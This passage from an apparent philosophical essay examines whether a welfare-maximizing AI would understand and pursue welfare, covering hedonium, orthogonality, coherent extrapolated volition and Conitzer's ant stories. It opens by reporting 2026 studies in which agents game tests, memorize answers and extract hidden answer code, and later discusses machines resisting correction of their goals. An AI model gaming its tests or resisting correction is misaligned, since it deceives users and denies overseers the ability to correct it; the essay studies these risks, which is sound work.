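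Newer systems exploit their tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of simple games in which the player sees one score while a hidden score records whether it behaves safely. Leading models got high visible scores and poor hidden ones without training on the games. Training them on the visible score raised that score, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

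*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-reading tool to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. For its compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to the visible tests.

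The gap between the two pass rates was usually larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI treat all of it as reward hacking, meaning the agent pursued the test score instead of the user's aim. But some of it may be ordinary incompetence, since a programmer can fail to make the parts of a large system work together even when trying to do what the user wants.

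Stronger models had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*. This seems to contradict *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey claiming that the risks of reward hacking grow directly with capability. Both could be true if stronger models exploit a given test less often but do more damage when they do, because people give them larger tasks and more freedom. *SpecBench* measures how far the agents fall short on fixed tasks, so it can't show whether the total risk is rising or falling.

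A report by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows how cheating can make a model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

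METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to detect, but worried that a later model with a cleaner record might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

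All these tests concern games and software, and none of the systems was trying to maximize anyone's welfare. But checking whether a program works is much easier than checking whether a life is going well. If capable systems pass software tests without doing what the user wants, designers have little reason to trust a high score on a test of welfare.

### The cheapest instance of the good

Suppose the agent's account of welfare contains no error. It maximizes exactly what some theory calls welfare, so a follower of the theory has nothing to regret. The result could still be horrifying, because with fixed resources the agent will choose whatever life yields the most welfare per unit of resources, and that need not be a good life. For example, it might replace one person with a thousand wired minds.

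If welfare is pleasure, maximizing it hard produces hedonium. A simple hedonist has no principled way to exclude this result, because on her theory a mind's other capacities are valuable only as means to pleasure.

Mill can exclude hedonium on principle, since the quality of pleasures is part of his theory. But the agent could then look for the smallest mind that can follow a Haydn quartet and fill the universe with copies of it. Each copy would have a higher pleasure, but its whole life would consist of hearing the quartet.

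Mill could answer that a listener with wider experience enjoys the quartet in a better way. If enough minimal connoisseurs can still make up for the difference, the agent will create that many. If no number can, and the same is true at every further step up in quality, the agent should instead put all its resources into the highest pleasure possible, even if only one mind can have it for a minute.

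If a preference theorist counts each satisfied preference as a gain, the easiest way to maximize welfare is to create beings that are easily pleased, such as minds that want only a lamp to stay lit. The debit view gives no reason to create such beings, and it does so on principle, because the example of thirst supports the view independently of any worry about powerful agents. But on that view, the easiest way to avoid frustrated preferences is to ensure that nobody exists who could have them.

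If the agent maximizes welfare as an objective list theory defines it, it will make token friendships. It might build two simple minds that feel affection for each other, let them meet once, and count that as a friendship. A list theorist can fairly object that friendship takes time, knowledge of the other person and concern that lasts through difficulties. This requirement isn't ad hoc, since people already distinguish friends from pleasant acquaintances. But the agent would then look for the shortest history and the least knowledge that make two beings friends. If the theorist sets a higher minimum than the concept of friendship requires, she is adding a further stipulation.

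| Theory | Cheapest instance | What could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonism | Hedonium | Nothing in the theory |
| Mill's qualitative hedonism | Minimal connoisseurs | Strict superiority at every step, which favours the most expensive pleasure |
| Preference theory, credit view | Easily pleased beings | Changing to the debit view, on which an empty world is at least as good as any other |
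| Objective list | Token friendships | The nature of friendship, up to a point, and then a stipulated minimum |

The problem arises for any theory on which some life has positive welfare, as long as lives add up and some yield more welfare than others for the resources they use. A theory of welfare can raise the minimum a life needs to have any value, or give small lives very little value, but some life will still yield the most welfare for the resources used. To guarantee that it won't be a small one, the utilitarian has to change how lives add up. She might hold that enough flourishing lives are better than any number of minimal ones, though this implies awkward breaks between lives that are close in quality. Or she might count each further copy of a life for less, but the agent would then make whichever differences used the fewest resources while still stopping two minds from counting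 as copies.

These are further stipulations, because they concern populations and don't follow from an account of what is good for one person. They may still be right, but a utilitarian who accepts one of them should expect to defend it in cases that don't involve hedonium, such as a choice between a small, prosperous population and a larger, poorer one.

How bad it would be to produce welfare with the fewest possible resources depends on how much a theory requires of a life. If a being needs real friends, an understanding of important truths and enjoyment of both, even the least resource-intensive one might have to be nearly as complex as a person, with a life most of us would be glad to have. On simple hedonism, it might need only whatever makes a feeling pleasant. Nobody yet knows how small a mind could be and still meet either requirement.

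## Would a more capable system understand welfare better than its designers?

Designers who don't know how small a mind can be and still feel pleasure might leave that question to the machine. A utilitarian can likewise hope that the machine would work out what welfare is. She can argue that an agent clever enough to remake the world would also recognize that smiles are not happiness, so the horrifying worlds in these objections would never come about.

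Her reply claims both that the agent would know what welfare is and that it would act on that knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) separates these claims in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*. He writes that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could easily surpass us in ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its motives would be up to its designers.

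### Knowing what welfare is

The claim about knowledge is most plausible for ordinary facts, since people often misjudge their own motives. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the one he had rejected. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons, such as liking the woman's smile, even when they had chosen a solemn face. An agent that could study brains closely would probably know better than these men what they liked and what would make them happy.

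Knowing what makes a life *good* is harder than knowing how it feels. A more capable system could know exactly how it feels to be Haydn or an oyster, but that wouldn't settle the dispute about which of those feelings matter, and how much. A commenter on *Superintelligence 24*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2015), worries that an AI without our evolutionary history would have no moral intuitions to start from, and that if designers supplied ours, it might later dismiss them as arbitrary.

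An agent with no such history would also lack the influences that hedonists blame for our horror at a life of bliss. It would never have grown attached to a status quo or learned from painful experience to avoid deception. If it still judged that friendship is good in itself, those debunking explanations would look much weaker. If it saw nothing missing from a life of bliss, though, a critic could answer that it couldn't recognize the other goods.

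Some hedonists face a further problem because they say we know that pleasure is good through direct acquaintance with it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that far surpasses us intellectually but has no experiences of its own. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, so she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a machine could predict everything people say about pleasure and still lack the evidence these hedonists rely on.

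### Acting on the knowledge

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

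The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without a desire, but it doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both as idealized mathematical agents and as physical ones.

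A moral realist, who believes there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks, may reply that some facts motivate everyone who understands them. If she is also a hedonist, she can say that anyone who really understands what pleasure is sees its value, and so wants to promote it. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan perfectly and still lack some faculty needed to understand such facts fully. The machine without experiences, for example, could work out how to produce pleasure, or paperclips, without appreciating why pleasure matters.

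The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, guesses that the realist's prediction is probably wrong but says nobody has ruled it out. That seems fair, because the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom himself notes that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a machine a particular goal.

The realist's prediction is also less comforting than it sounds. If pleasure is the only good and everyone who understands this is moved to maximize pleasure, then any machine that became wise enough, even a paperclip maximizer, would pursue hedonium regardless of the goal its designers had chosen.

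If the realist is wrong, a machine that discovers a mistake in the goal its designers gave it still has a reason to keep that goal. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it will usually resist changes to them. A machine built to produce smiles could learn that its designers had meant happiness, and would then have a reason to stop them from correcting it. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about its own goals, like becoming compassionate. Designers could use this exception by giving the machine the goal of finding out what they meant and pursuing that.

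### Petersen's superethical machine

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that something like this might happen without any special effort by the designers. He starts from principles that Bostrom accepts and uses the example of a machine that aims to maximize paperclips.

Even the goal of making paperclips leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if they will never hold paper because the machine has used it all up. Nobody could program every answer in advance, and a goal such as happiness would leave even more questions open. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is.

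Learning requires a standard for getting things right. If the standard is some further goal, then that was the machine's real final goal all along, but if there is no standard, any change of goal is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. He thinks people revise their final goals this way. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, we think he has acquired better values, not merely different ones.

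Coherence also applies over time, because a coherent planner has to cooperate with her future selves. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street works out what life would be like for a similar character, Hortense. To save money, Hortense schedules painful surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. But when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and want to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

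For software, it is often unclear who counts as a future self. A program can split, copy itself or exchange memories with other programs, so there may be no sharp line between its own later stages and its descendants. Bostrom suggests that we might identify such agents by a continuing purpose. Petersen adds that this continuity also extends back to the agent's designers. On this view, the machine will recognize that its designers built it to pursue their goals, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own. It will therefore try to understand why people want paperclips, and then make only useful ones.

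Even if the designer is a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone into paperclips, her goals grew out of other people's, and Petersen thinks the machine will find no sharp line between hers and theirs. It will therefore look for the most coherent way to combine everybody's goals, which he says is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. A superintelligence would be exceptionally good at this, and so "superethical".

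Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from a machine's successors back to its designers. A machine protects its goals in its successors because they can then help to achieve those goals, but it has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. People don't give up contraception when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction. Petersen could reply that people already have settled goals, while the machine is still working out its own and needs its designers' intentions as evidence. That is a good reply if the machine's goal refers to what its designers meant. But coherence alone doesn't require the goal to do so, since a plan to fill the galaxy with useless 20-nanometre clips can be coherent. Petersen himself reports Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering.

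If the argument succeeds, the agent would respect what people want, much as the preference theory recommends, and would not wirehead people who object. But Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough that the machine doesn't have to learn them. He concedes that if designers could define one kind of paperclip exactly, "we would still be in serious trouble". Some definitions of pleasure might fall under this exception, such as the number in a reward circuit. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30 percent.

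### Literal genies and present models

The genie in Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) takes its instructions literally, but large language models don't seem to. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He contrasted it with an older story by Yudkowsky, in which you wish for your mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building and a genie throws her out of it.

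Barnett distinguishes between a machine understanding human values, reliably telling us which outcomes are good, and caring about bringing them about. He agrees that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser and Helm wrote their paper, always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he says they also thought it would be hard to get a usable statement of those values from a machine. Since GPT-4 answers moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, he concludes that this part of the problem is easier than they had thought, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

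Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that making a machine predict well is straightforward in theory, but shaping what it prefers is hard. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes shaping the machine's preferences harder. Another participant argued that a designer could just as easily tell a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a model built into the system would know the context of the decision, while a stranger on the phone wouldn't.

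Vojta Kovařík took a middle position. He thinks current models do care about our preferences, but the difficulty is making powerful systems care robustly. Those systems would have to generalize correctly, without merely seeking approval, and their concern would have to survive much stronger optimization.

Barnett is right that "literal" no longer describes the leading systems well. Someone who asks a current chatbot how to make her family happy is unlikely to get a plan for paralysing their faces into smiles. But the coding tests of 2026 show that a system can interpret language well and still not do what the user wants. The agent that memorized answers to its tests almost certainly didn't think its user wanted that instead of a working compiler. The model that encouraged harmful habits only in users who rewarded it wasn't acting out of ignorance either, since it had to tell those users from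 the rest.

These are failures in what systems do, and better understanding may not fix them. They don't show that a far more capable system would behave the same way, since developers may find better training methods. But they are evidence against assuming that a system that understood welfare would act on that understanding.

Barnett's usable statement of human values has another limit. A model asked about a universe of hedonium would probably describe it as dreadful, because most of the people whose writing it was trained on would say so. This makes the model a good source on what people think, but its answer gives a hedonist no reason to change her mind, since it reflects the same reaction she calls a bias. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, and that may be correct as a reading of what Yudkowsky originally asked for. But a maximizer would apply the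 model's answers to worlds that no human has ever had to judge, and agreement with people in ordinary cases wouldn't ensure that those answers were good.

### Asking what we would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tries to go beyond people's present opinions. Designers would program a machine to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act on those wishes where they agree. The machine would do the research that its designers can't, and it would have a reason to act on what it learned because its goal is defined by the result of that research.

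Muehlhauser and Helm recommend exploring theories that apply idealized preferences to machines. They think such a theory would allow for moral progress, unlike a fixed list of today's values, and could remove contradictions within a person's preferences. It might also reduce disagreement between people. For example, if one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, they may have less to disagree about if both learn that neither exists.

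Another advantage they mention is that extrapolation may simplify our values. A person who could choose her own preferences might not keep the craving for ice cream that evolution and culture gave her. But the same reasoning could apply to friendship. If Silverstein is right that we value reality and friendship for themselves only because they have usually made us happy, a fully informed person might keep only the desire for happiness. Her extrapolated wish would then be for bliss. Or she might endorse her attachments anyway, as most parents go on loving their children after learning why evolution favours it. The method doesn't favour either outcome, so it doesn't rule out a wired world. It makes that world depend on what people would want after reflection, which is at least a better test than asking them once they are wired.

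Muehlhauser and Helm list many open questions, including whose values the machine should extrapolate, by what procedure, whether those values will converge, and whether the machine could extrapolate them without doing unacceptable harm. They are especially doubtful about Yudkowsky's additional condition that people "had grown up farther together", presumably because the result would depend on what sort of upbringing the machine imagined.

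They also suggest starting with the brain's deliberative system. The brain seems to contain several systems for assigning value, including one that repeats whatever worked before and a deliberative one that compares imagined outcomes. People may choose inconsistently because these systems disagree, so researchers might get a more consistent set of values from the deliberative system alone. This would probably discount the craving of someone who keeps pressing a button for stimulation, but not a considered decision to enter Nozick's experience machine. Relying on one system also requires a prior judgment about which of a person's desires matter.

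### Asking for what is right

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a different instruction, which he calls moral rightness. The machine would find out what is objectively right and do it, even if people would not want that on reflection. One reason to prefer this instruction, according to a commenter on KatjaGrace's post, is that our true values might involve unacceptable suffering. Haggstrom doubts that objective morality exists, but suggests that designers could tell the machine to shut itself down if it found none.

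Bostrom's main worry is that the morally right act might be terrible for us. In a passage Haggstrom quotes, he supposes that an act is morally right and permissible only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If so, the machine might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom says it might first produce computronium, matter arranged for the most efficient computation, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. We would probably all die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

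If hedonism is true, a machine that builds hedonium to maximize welfare knows what welfare is and acts on that knowledge, so it makes neither of the mistakes that the utilitarian hoped intelligence would prevent. The hope that a wise machine would never build hedonium therefore assumes that hedonism is false. A hedonist can argue that a more capable machine wouldn't mistake molecular smiley faces or dopamine for welfare, but then she has to accept that a machine with greater understanding would build hedonium.

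Haggstrom describes a bleaker possibility in which evolution has deluded us about how happy we are, and every sentient being in fact suffers more than it enjoys. The machine would then find that the best balance of pleasure over suffering it could achieve was zero, and would try to reach it by exterminating all sentient life.

Bostrom suggests that the machine in the hedonium case could convert everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. He says he would be inclined to prefer this compromise. He admits that the preference does not always put morality first, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

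Haggstrom disagrees. He thinks a moral comparison should ignore the other galaxies, because the two plans differ only in what happens to the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium could have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than all other wrongs ever committed on Earth combined. He adds that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

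They disagree about whether to measure the loss as a fraction or as an amount. If each of the other galaxies also supports 10⁴⁵ blissful beings, there are about 10⁵⁶ in all, and the preserve reduces that total by only one part in a hundred billion. The loss is still about 10⁴⁵ blissful lives, the same as if the Milky Way were the only galaxy. A classical utilitarian has to count the amount, unless she gives each additional galaxy of hedonium less weight and so no longer values each pleasure independently of the others. Haggstrom compares judging the loss as a fraction to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

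Another commenter on KatjaGrace's post, diegocaleiro, finds Haggstrom's view uncaring towards the people who brought about so much good. He also argues that we may still be uncertain about morality after the machine has thought about it, and that if the universe is infinite, adding a finite amount of good may make no moral difference. As someone in the discussion pointed out, the argument from infinity proves too much, because it would make every finite act morally irrelevant. Uncertainty is a better reason for a preserve, but it is a reason to doubt the machine's conclusion, which Bostrom's case assumes is true.

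The compromise also depends on which moral theories the universe is divided between. A galaxy devoted to noble struggle might contain more suffering than happiness, and a negative utilitarian couldn't accept it however far away it was. The conflict can also arise over less than the whole universe. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Creating such beings could make the world better from an impartial point of view, but also make ordinary moral rules much more demanding for everyone else. A machine that did what is right might then take most of what people have, even if nobody had asked it to maximize pleasure.

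### Instructions from ants

All these proposals require designers to give an instruction that still makes sense when the machine has options they can't imagine. Conitzer argues that this would be difficult even if the machine obeyed perfectly. Since humans can't give an example of an option they can't conceive of, he imagines people who serve ants and do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

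In Conitzer's first story, the people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but they never study disease, so a plague wipes out whole colonies. In the second, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer then tries restricting what the people may do. If they may only give information, they can't explain an infection to the ants. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead a sick ant away but can't develop a medicine.

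In another story, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, while people spread through the galaxy to defend it. This reverses Bostrom's compromise, since the rest of the universe serves the preserve. The arrangement keeps the ants safe but stops them from moving to other planets, which they might have wanted if they had understood what planets are.

In the last story, which resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

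Conitzer suggests that the council might end up simply maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain. This conclusion is easy to reach because the council can ask how an option feels to the ants even when the ants can't understand it. A machine looking for a goal that applies to every possible world might settle on human pleasure for the same reason. But a goal that applies to every world isn't necessarily the right one. He points out that the decision would reflect the council's view of what is good for ants, not the ants' concepts or desires.

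He thinks moral realism would make it easier to trust such a council, because if there is a fact about what is right, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to find it. But he asks whether we would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a certain kind of lizard.

Conitzer's ant analogy may exaggerate the gap between people and a superintelligence. He allows that people, with enough effort and help, might be able to understand a superintelligence's options and usefully weigh in on its decisions, though he sees little reason to be confident of this. Unlike the ants, people can also say in advance that they don't want to be replaced or rewired, whatever the alternatives turn out to be. A machine could follow that request without settling what welfare is, but it might then have to withhold changes that people would have welcomed.
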